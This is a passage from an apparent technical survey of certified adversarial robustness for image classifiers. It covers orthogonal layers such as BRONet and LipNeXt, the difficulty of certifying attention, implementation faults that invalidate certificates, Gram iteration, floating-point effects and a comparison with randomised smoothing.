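For a convolution, BRONet applies the formula at each spatial frequency, with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose. Each matrix it inverts has only as many rows as V has columns. Unlike SOC and LOT, the formula needs no power series or iteration. Its main restriction is that Q is always symmetric, so one layer cannot rotate a plane by a quarter turn, although two reflections in succession can.

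BRONet's developers also compared layers in similar networks trained with generated images, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reprints the results. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, CRA was 78.3% for BRO, 78.2% for SOC, 78.1% for GloRo-style regularisation, 77.7% for Cayley, 76.8% for SLL, 76.6% for Cholesky and 76.4% for LOT. The spread is under 2 points, compared with more than 5 in the equal-time comparison, though that one included different layers and no generated images. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, SOC was ahead of BRO, with 27.8% against 27.2%.

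### LipNeXt: updates on the orthogonal manifold

The Cayley, Cholesky and BRO layers all compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers, and every training step has to differentiate through that computation. LipNeXt instead stores an orthogonal matrix X and changes it by small rotations. Mathematicians call the set of orthogonal matrices a manifold, meaning a smooth curved surface, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it. LipNeXt's update stays on it:

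1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. Form the skew-symmetric matrix S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. This keeps the part of the gradient that rotates X and drops the part that would stretch it.
3. Replace X by X·exp(−ηS), where η sets the step size.

As in SOC, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In practice, LipNeXt combines this with Adam, a common optimiser that scales each entry by running averages of past gradients. The equations in the paper's text include the multiplication by Xᵀ in step 2, but the pseudocode omits it and, as written, would not keep X orthogonal.

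Computing the exponential exactly would take too long. Large networks train with small steps, however, so the matrix A = −ηS is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt picks the number of terms from A's Frobenius norm:

- below 0.05, it uses I + A + A²/2;
- from 0.05 to 0.25, it adds A³/6;
- from 0.25 to 1, it also adds A⁴/24;
- from 1 upwards, it computes the full exponential.

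SOC also truncates the exponential series, but it needs more terms because it approximates the whole orthogonal map, which can be far from the identity.

How much each shortcut distorts lengths depends on the eigenvalues of A, which come in pairs ±iμ, where μ is at most the Frobenius norm of A divided by √2. The shortest formula multiplies lengths in the corresponding directions by √(1 + μ⁴/4), which is at most 1.0000002. Because it always stretches slightly, a thousand such updates could stretch lengths by up to 0.02%. The longer formulas shrink lengths instead, by at most 0.004% and 0.08% per update.

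To remove these errors, LipNeXt computes a singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of every epoch and replaces X by UVᵀ. This polar correction sets every singular value to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to X. The correction is slow, but running it only once per epoch keeps the added time acceptable.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that regularly moves the weights halfway back to an earlier version. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity with a quarter turn gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt therefore adds up the recent matrices A, returns to the earlier weights and applies half the total. In this example, the result is an eighth of a turn.

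On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters had 73.2% CRA at 36/255. It had 72.3% without the polar correction and 72.4% without Lookahead.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

These updates work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on a convolution kernel. LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices therefore only mix the channels at each position of the feature map. To move information between positions, LipNeXt shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges, and leaves the other three quarters in place. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length.

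A full block computes

σ(MRᵀS(R(x + p)) + b),

where S is now the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices, and p is a learned value for each position. R changes which combinations of channels move, so that the shift doesn't always affect the same ones. Adding p tells the network where each value sits in the image, and cannot change the distance between two inputs.

The activation σ takes the absolute value of the first three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of only half the channels, orthogonal matrices could turn it into MaxMin. At the end, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions. This step is also 1-Lipschitz, because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between the vectors.

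Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions on a single channel with circular padding. Such a convolution preserves every distance if and only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution is then a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The theorem is false as stated. The proof shows that the squares of the kernel's entries must add up to 1 and that the entries themselves must add up to 1 or −1. It then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives only 1 ≤ N for a kernel with N nonzero entries, but treats this as an equality. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) on a signal of three pixels is a counterexample, because its three circular shifts are perpendicular vectors of length 1, which makes the convolution orthogonal.

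The statement is true if the feature map is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k × k kernel. An orthogonal convolution requires the kernel to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. Suppose the kernel has several nonzero entries. If we read them row by row and shift the kernel so that the first lands on the last, no other nonzero entries overlap. The inner product is then the product of these two entries, which is not zero, so the convolution is not orthogonal. On a 16 × 16 map like LiResNet's, the size condition holds for kernels up to 8 pixels wide.

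The theorem doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels, which have many more orthogonal kernels. BCOP's two-pixel convolutions, for example, leave some combinations of channels in place and shift the rest. LipNeXt's RᵀS(Rx) does the same with five groups of channels. LipNeXt can thus be seen as using BCOP's building block with an activation after each step, whereas BCOP combines several steps into one kernel.

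Without shifts, CRA on CIFAR-10 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. Padding with zeros instead of wrapping around gave 72.6%. When Hu and colleagues removed the position values p, zero padding did slightly better than wrapping, 72.4% against 72.1%. They think zeros at the border also indicate position. The choice of activation changed the result by less than a percentage point.

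### Results up to two billion parameters

The first table compares networks trained without generated images, using figures from the LipNeXt paper. "Cholesky LiResNet" is the network with the added dense layers.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cholesky LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
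| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Cholesky LiResNet | 83 million | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
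| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Cholesky LiResNet | 83 million | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt is the fairest test of the design because it is about as large as BRONet. It has higher CRA than BRONet at every radius on all three datasets, by 0.6 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10. Its lead over LiResNet on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than it appears in the table, since the original LiResNet paper reports 30.6% at 36/255 without generated images.

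Making LipNeXt four times larger raised CRA at 36/255 on every dataset, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered CRA at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on small datasets. AOL Large still has the highest CRA on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, with 49.0%.

Generated images allowed a larger network to keep improving.

| Network with generated images | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-10: CRA at 108/255 | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-100: CRA at 108/255 |
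|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesky LiResNet | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.5% | 62.1% | 50.1% | 29.0% |
| BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% | 62.1% | 51.2% | 27.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |

The largest LipNeXt leads in every column but the last, where the Cholesky network from 2023 remains ahead.

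On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, so the clean accuracies within each row of the next table come from different networks.

| Network | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | CRA at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Cholesky LiResNet | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | — | — |
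| BRONet | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | — | — |
| BRONet | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | — | — |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 8-point gain at ε = 1 is over LiResNet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters and is the only earlier network in the comparison with a result at that radius. At ε = 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. With generated images, BRONet comes within 0.5 points of the larger network, with 86 million parameters.

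Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with ε = 1. At a depth of 32 blocks, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth at a width of 2,048 helped much less. CRA was 26.2% with 32 blocks, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

On eight H100 graphics cards, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, although Brau and colleagues warn that its guarantee then also depends on arithmetic precision. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently.

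LipNeXt is also the most recent image-classification result that Brau and colleagues cite in their tutorial.

### Why attention is harder to certify

LipNeXt follows transformers in alternating between mixing positions and mixing channels, but it omits attention, their central operation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each by a vector, called a token. Attention multiplies the tokens by a weight matrix, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the resulting vectors. The averaging weights depend on the dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

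This dependence means the slope has no upper limit. For example, if three tokens are the numbers 0, a and −a, and all the learned weights are 1, then the first token's dot products are all zero, so the three tokens count equally and its output is 0. If the first token increases slightly, attention weight moves from −a towards a, and the output rises at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single constant covers every a. Pixel values are bounded, so attention has a finite constant on images, but it can be very large.

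Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so its slope grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero.

Brau and colleagues describe several replacements for standard attention. One makes attention Lipschitz by scoring pairs of tokens with their negative squared distance instead of their dot product, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another rescales the scores during training. LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, uses scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalisation with a version that only subtracts the mean.

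Hu and colleagues tested two alternatives, a 1-Lipschitz form of attention called OLSA and a spatial MLP, in networks with 12 blocks and 256 channels. The spatial MLP mixes positions with a learned matrix that doesn't depend on the image.

| Network | CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 | CRA on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| OLSA with ordinary feed-forward layers | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Spatial MLP with ordinary feed-forward layers | 62.6% | 33.7% |
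| Spatial MLP with linear residual layers | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| LiResNet | 66.3% | 37.8% |

They attribute most of the gap to the loose bounds of Lipschitz attention. In later tests, adding spatial MLPs to LiResNet's convolutions changed CRA by at most 0.3 points. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

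## 2023–2026: implementations that broke the guarantee

The theorems behind certified radii are about real numbers, but programs round numbers, cut infinite series short and stop iterations early. These errors can make the computed Lipschitz constant too small or shift the network's scores, so the program may certify a radius that isn't safe.

### Faults in GloRo's code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code of GloRo, the method that gives a classifier an extra "not certified" class. They found three faults:

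- The code adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when it estimates a layer's norm. If the layer's weights are small, the estimate comes out too low. SLL's unsound certificates had a similar cause.
- The code handles ties incorrectly. If all the scores are equal, it certifies the input at every radius, although the input may lie exactly on a decision boundary.
- If the weights are extremely small, rounding can turn the computed Lipschitz constant into zero. The code then certifies every input.

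To demonstrate the first fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network and rescaled its weights without meaningfully changing its true Lipschitz constant. GloRo's code reported a CRA of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 were certified by the code but had adversarial examples within that distance, so at most 13.2% of the test images can be robust at that radius.

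They prepared this network deliberately, as a dishonest supplier of models might. The faults mattered much less for three networks they trained normally with GloRo. Replacing GloRo's code with a sound calculation lowered CRA by 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. These networks were fully connected, so the comparison doesn't directly confirm GloRo's published results for convolutional networks.

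### Why power iteration overstates the radius

Even correctly written power iteration can underestimate a weight matrix's spectral norm and so overstate the network's certified robustness. Its estimate is the factor by which the matrix lengthens the current vector. That factor can't exceed the spectral norm, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the iteration may never find that direction.

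Suppose a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.98, and v starts with equal parts of both singular directions. The first estimate of the largest singular value is 0.990, and after ten rounds it is still only 0.994. A program that stops when the estimate hardly changes could stop here, below the true value of 1.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) measured power iteration's error on random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Power iteration approached the true norm from below, and for some matrices it took up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully. The paper also tested an earlier method that uses power iteration to bound the norms of convolutions. For one layer of a trained ResNet-18, that method gave a bound of 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. The reference value also came from power iteration,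 so the true norm is probably at least 2.05.

If a program underestimates the norm of each of 20 layers by 1%, the Lipschitz bound it computes is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 times the correct one. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so the program overstates the radius by about 22% (1/0.818 ≈ 1.22). With a margin of 1.2 and a computed bound of 1, it reports a radius of 0.85, but the radius computed from the correct norms is only 0.69.

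The reported radius may still be safe, because the product of the norms usually exceeds the network's true Lipschitz constant. But this gap isn't proven to be large enough to offset the error, and it is smaller in networks designed to have tight bounds.

### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For a matrix G, it works as follows:

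1. Replace G by GᵀG, its Gram matrix. This squares every singular value.
2. Repeat step 1 until it has run n times.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result.
4. Take the square root of that number n times to undo the squaring.

The Frobenius norm equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. In exact arithmetic, the method therefore gives a valid upper bound after any number of squarings. Each squaring tightens the bound by making the largest singular value more dominant. For diag(2, 0.5), the bound is 2.06 with no squaring, 2.002 after one and 2.000004 after two. For the matrix with singular values 1 and 0.98, it falls from 1.40 to 1.0006 after six squarings.

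The bound is least tight when all the singular values are equal, as in an orthogonal matrix. With r equal singular values, it is too high by a factor of r^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹). For r = 1,000 and n = 10, the excess is 0.34%. Twenty such layers would make the certified radius about 7% too small, but the certificate would still be valid.

Repeated squaring can make the entries overflow, so the program divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each multiplication and restores these factors at the end. In the tests on random matrices, Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 rounds. Each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

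For a convolution with circular padding, the program applies Gram iteration to the small matrix at each spatial frequency and takes the largest bound. Bounding all the layers of a ResNet-18 took 0.04 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for full singular value decompositions. A convolution with zero padding is part of a circular convolution on a slightly larger image, so a bound computed at that larger size is also valid for the zero-padded convolution.

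### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Gram iteration can still give a bound that is too low if the program rounds intermediate results. Tobler and colleagues dealt with this in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets its specification. They proved that if the certifier certifies a list of scores at radius ε, no perturbation of length at most ε can change the predicted class of any input that produces those scores. The proof covers both calculating the Lipschitz bounds and comparing them with the margins. They assumed a few standard results without proof, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

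The program calculates with exact fractions. To stop these from growing too long, it cuts the matrix entries to 16 decimal places after each Gram step. If A is the matrix before the cut, A′ the matrix after it and E = A − A′, then

‖A‖₂ ≤ ‖A′‖₂ + ‖E‖₂.

The program adds a bound on ‖E‖₂ at each step, so the cuts can't make the final result too small. It computes square roots by Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces r by (r + x/r)/2 and approaches √x from above. Starting from 2, the estimates of √2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

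The certifier computes Lipschitz bounds with exact fractions, which is slow. The bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though certifying each image then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.0% at ε = 0.141, less than half that of the best convolutional networks, whose certification code has not been proved correct.

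### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. Murray, who also worked on the Dafny certifier, tested this assumption in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. A network that rounds its results is not Lipschitz, because rounding can put the outputs for two almost identical inputs a fixed step apart.

Murray found inputs that broke the Dafny program's certificates when the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic. These failures occurred at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual test radii found none for the normally trained networks.

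He then altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search broke 24 of its 9,549 certificates at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it broke 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The search may have missed others.

Murray's solution is to subtract bounds on the rounding errors from the margin. Let m be the computed margin over a rival class, and let K bound how fast the exact margin can change. Let E₁ bound the rounding error in the margin at the image x, and E₂ the error at any point within ε of x. The certificate follows in three steps:

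1. The exact margin at x is at least m − E₁.
2. At any point within ε, the exact margin is at least m − E₁ − Kε.
3. The computed margin at that point is at least m − E₁ − Kε − E₂.

If the last quantity is positive for every rival class, the prediction cannot change. The program must also rule out overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the format.

The program finds E₁ and E₂ by working forward through the layers. Each layer can multiply the existing error by roughly the layer's norm, and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. These worst-case bounds can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, the program can tighten them by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The table shows CRA for 32-bit networks.

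| Dataset and radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding bounds | Bounds tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost the most because CIFAR-10 images have large norms compared with the test radius, so rounding errors are large relative to Kε. A network with the same architecture, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 0.8 points.

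Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and added a bound on its rounding error, which cut the time needed to calculate the CIFAR-10 norms to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant checked his theorems but not the Python program that applies them. The Dafny certifier's code is verified, but it ignores the rounding in the network that Murray's program accounts for.

### Truncated series and low precision

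SOC and LipNeXt both truncate the series for the matrix exponential, but at different stages. SOC uses the truncated series in every forward pass. With 12 terms, the effect on the Lipschitz constant is negligible by Singla and Feizi's error bound. With six terms, a layer could lengthen some vectors by about 0.5%, which could reach 10% over 20 layers. The error bound assumes that the norm of the skew-symmetric matrix is at most 1.8, so a certifier has to bound that norm from above.

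LipNeXt uses the shortened series only to update its weights during training. If its polar correction is the last change to the weights, the earlier truncation errors don't affect the certificates.

Rounding the corrected weights can still leave them no longer exactly orthogonal. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits, which rounds 0.6 to about 0.6016 and 0.8 to about 0.8008. The orthogonal matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) then lengthens every vector by 0.16%. The blocks of a 32-block LipNeXt contain 64 matrix multiplications. If each lengthened vectors by this much, the Lipschitz bound would be about 1.105 instead of 1. Storing the weights in 32-bit format would make this error negligible.

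Hu and colleagues don't report how far the finished matrices are from orthogonal, or which number format they used to compute the certificates.

Murray's method would not certify a network that ran entirely in bfloat16. Its error bounds become useless when the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, reaches 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs in bfloat16, the product is 16. Even in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, his program certified nothing. Graphics processors often sum 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, but Murray left this case to future work.

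Neither Murray nor Tobler et al. tested SOC or LipNeXt. Their programs support only fully connected ReLU networks, so independently checking the published certificates would require new software.

### What a sound procedure must include

A sound certification procedure would have to do the following:

1. Use the weights exactly as the deployed network stores them, after any conversion to a smaller format.
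2. Bound every layer's Lipschitz constant from above, including the effects of rounding and truncation. For a matrix Q that should be orthogonal, the program can use ‖Q‖₂² ≤ 1 + ‖QᵀQ − I‖_F, where F marks the Frobenius norm, instead of assuming that the norm is 1.
3. Compare the predicted class with every other class, including any with the same score, and require a lead larger than Kε plus the rounding errors.
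4. Rule out overflow for every input within ε.
5. Ensure that the deployed hardware and software follow the arithmetic rules that the proof assumes.

Attacks are still worth running, since a single adversarial example inside a certified radius proves the certificate wrong. But faulty certificates can pass this test, as happened with SLL.

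## 2026: how the guarantee compares with other defences

The main alternatives to Lipschitz certificates are adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing, all of which can be applied to a network whose Lipschitz constant is unknown.

Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the result. Brau and colleagues point out that the search only approximates the worst perturbation, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. The trained network runs at normal speed, but we can measure its robustness only by attacking it.

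Formal verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as constraints for a solver. A complete verifier either proves that the prediction cannot change or returns an adversarial example. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, so most recent verifiers solve an easier version and sometimes return "unknown". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no complete verifier had yet handled a network with more than about 100,000 activations.

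### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz argument

Randomised smoothing runs any classifier, called the base classifier, on many copies of an image x, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier predicts class c for a noisy copy of x. These probabilities change gradually as x changes, because the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap.

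Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for every class c. The proof has four steps:

1. Let f be 1 where the base classifier predicts c and 0 elsewhere. If x moves in the direction of a unit vector u, p_c changes at the rate E[f(x + σX)·uᵀX]/σ, where E is the average over a standard Gaussian vector X.
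2. The average of f is p = p_c(x). Among all functions with this average and values between 0 and 1, the rate is highest for the one that equals 1 exactly where uᵀX ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p).
3. For that function the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the bell curve, the derivative of Φ.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two cancels φ and leaves 1/σ.

Let p_A be the probability of the predicted class and p_B that of the runner-up. The difference between their transformed scores can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so the prediction cannot change within

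R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues had proved the same radius by a different method. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each score separately.

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, and 1.16 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Without the transform, the certificates are much smaller. The probability p_c itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, which gives a radius of 0.25 in the first case and at most 0.31 for any probabilities at this σ.

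Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than this radius, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version changes its prediction.

The constant 1/σ depends only on the noise, so the base classifier can be a transformer with no finite Lipschitz constant, but it has to recognise very noisy images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 28, while the certified radii are around 1.

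### Why smoothing needs many forward passes

No practical formula gives p_A exactly for a neural network, so a program has to draw N noisy copies of the input, count the predictions and compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with a chosen probability.

Suppose that all N copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, this would happen with probability pᴺ. Allowing a 0.1% chance of error, we can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/N). The table shows the radius this gives for σ = 0.5, using the bound p_B ≤ 1 − p_A.

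| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote therefore needs thousands of forward passes to certify a large radius, and each further tenfold increase in passes adds less to the radius. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues say the usual number is thousands to tens of thousands per image, which has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer. At 10,000 passes per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 500 million forward passes, compared with 50,000 for a Lipschitz network.

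Hu and colleagues consider even an error rate below 0.1% unsuitable for security-critical uses. A lower error rate needs more samples. The certificate also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, so a deployed program has to sample again to make its prediction. It may abstain if the vote is too close.

### Accuracy at the same radius

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 37% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. The best Lipschitz result described above at that radius, LipNeXt's in 2026, is almost 15 points lower at 22.4%, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since a test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 points. Hu and colleagues note that later smoothing methods improved on the 2019 result by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying.

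On CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier certified more images than AOL Large at a large radius but fewer at a small one. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 that certified 36.2% of images at radius 1, compared with 23.7% for AOL Large. At radius 0.25 it certified 52.7%, while AOL Large certified 56.4% at the slightly larger radius of 72/255 ≈ 0.28. Less noise would raise the smoothed classifier's accuracy at small radii and lower it at large ones.

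Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, citing a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues. That figure is not comparable with the certified ones because the study measured perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, as Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 per value, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. But an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ limit does not.

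| Defence | Guarantee | Computation per image | Norm | Example of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | Certain, if the program is sound | One forward pass | Mostly ℓ2 | ImageNet, 22.4% certified at ℓ2 radius 1 (2026) |
| Randomised smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability | Thousands of forward passes or more | ℓ2 with Gaussian noise | ImageNet, 37% certified at ℓ2 radius 1 (2019) |
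| Formal verification | Certain, if the program is sound | A solver run, which may take very long | Often ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 50.9% certified at ℓ2 radius 36/255 (KW, in GloRo's 2021 comparison) |
| Adversarial training | None | One forward pass | Often ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 74% under ℓ∞ attack (2024) |

Only the first two rows use the same dataset, norm and radius. The verification figure is old and is included only for historical context. At the radius used in the first two rows, LipNeXt reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on generated images.

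### Why certified accuracy is still low

For a given network, CRA can fall below the accuracy under attack only if the certificates are too small or the attacks too weak. Too little capacity, too little data or a conflict between robustness and accuracy would instead make the network itself less robust, which could explain why certified networks as a group do worse than adversarially trained ones.

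Loose certificates are the main obstacle for ordinary networks, such as the ResNet-50 that Khromov and Singh measured. Certificates are much tighter in networks designed for certification. For example, better certificates could have added at most about 6 points of CRA for the Cayley network.

Prach and Lampert's training-set experiments also suggest that the bounds are not the main problem. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using a loss that penalised small margins. A fully connected AOL network reached almost perfect CRA on the training images even at ε = 1, but did much worse on test images. The bounds were therefore tight enough, and the network large enough, to certify nearly all the training images.

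This is evidence that the networks have enough capacity, at least for 50,000 images. Hu, Leino and colleagues had taken LiResNet's failure to fit the same training set as a sign that it was too small, but the new result suggests that longer training without augmentation can overcome such a failure. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

A theorem in Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) gives a reason to expect this. Under certain assumptions about the data and the weights, a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant at least proportional to √(nd/p). A smooth fit therefore needs on the order of nd parameters, although about n can be enough to fit the labels alone. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, and for ImageNet at its usual resolution it is about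 180 billion, far more than LipNeXt's two billion parameters. These numbers are not thresholds, because the theorem leaves out constants and real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a large enough network will generalise.

The strongest evidence points to a lack of data. Prach and Lampert trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10 and gave smaller training sets proportionally more epochs to keep the computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of CRA at 36/255. More computation without more data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. With long enough training, convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well.

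If the trend continued, 20 more points of CRA would take 16 times as much data. The trend must eventually slow because CRA cannot exceed 100%, and the curve for MNIST already flattens near the top. Generated images can supply some of the extra data, and the trend also held for them in Prach and Lampert's experiments. The most compute-intensive adversarially trained network used 300 million generated images, according to Brau and colleagues. The scaling law from that study predicts that going from 74% to its plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the computation already used.

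Prach and Lampert also proved that robust learning can need exponentially more data than ordinary learning. In their example, the first d − 1 entries of each input are randomly 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last entry is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

- An ordinary classifier only has to read the sign of the last entry, and is always correct.
- An attacker can set that entry to zero with a perturbation of length δ, so a robust classifier has to use the other entries.
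- A perfectly robust classifier exists, but learning it means seeing nearly every combination of those entries, because the label of one combination reveals nothing about the others.

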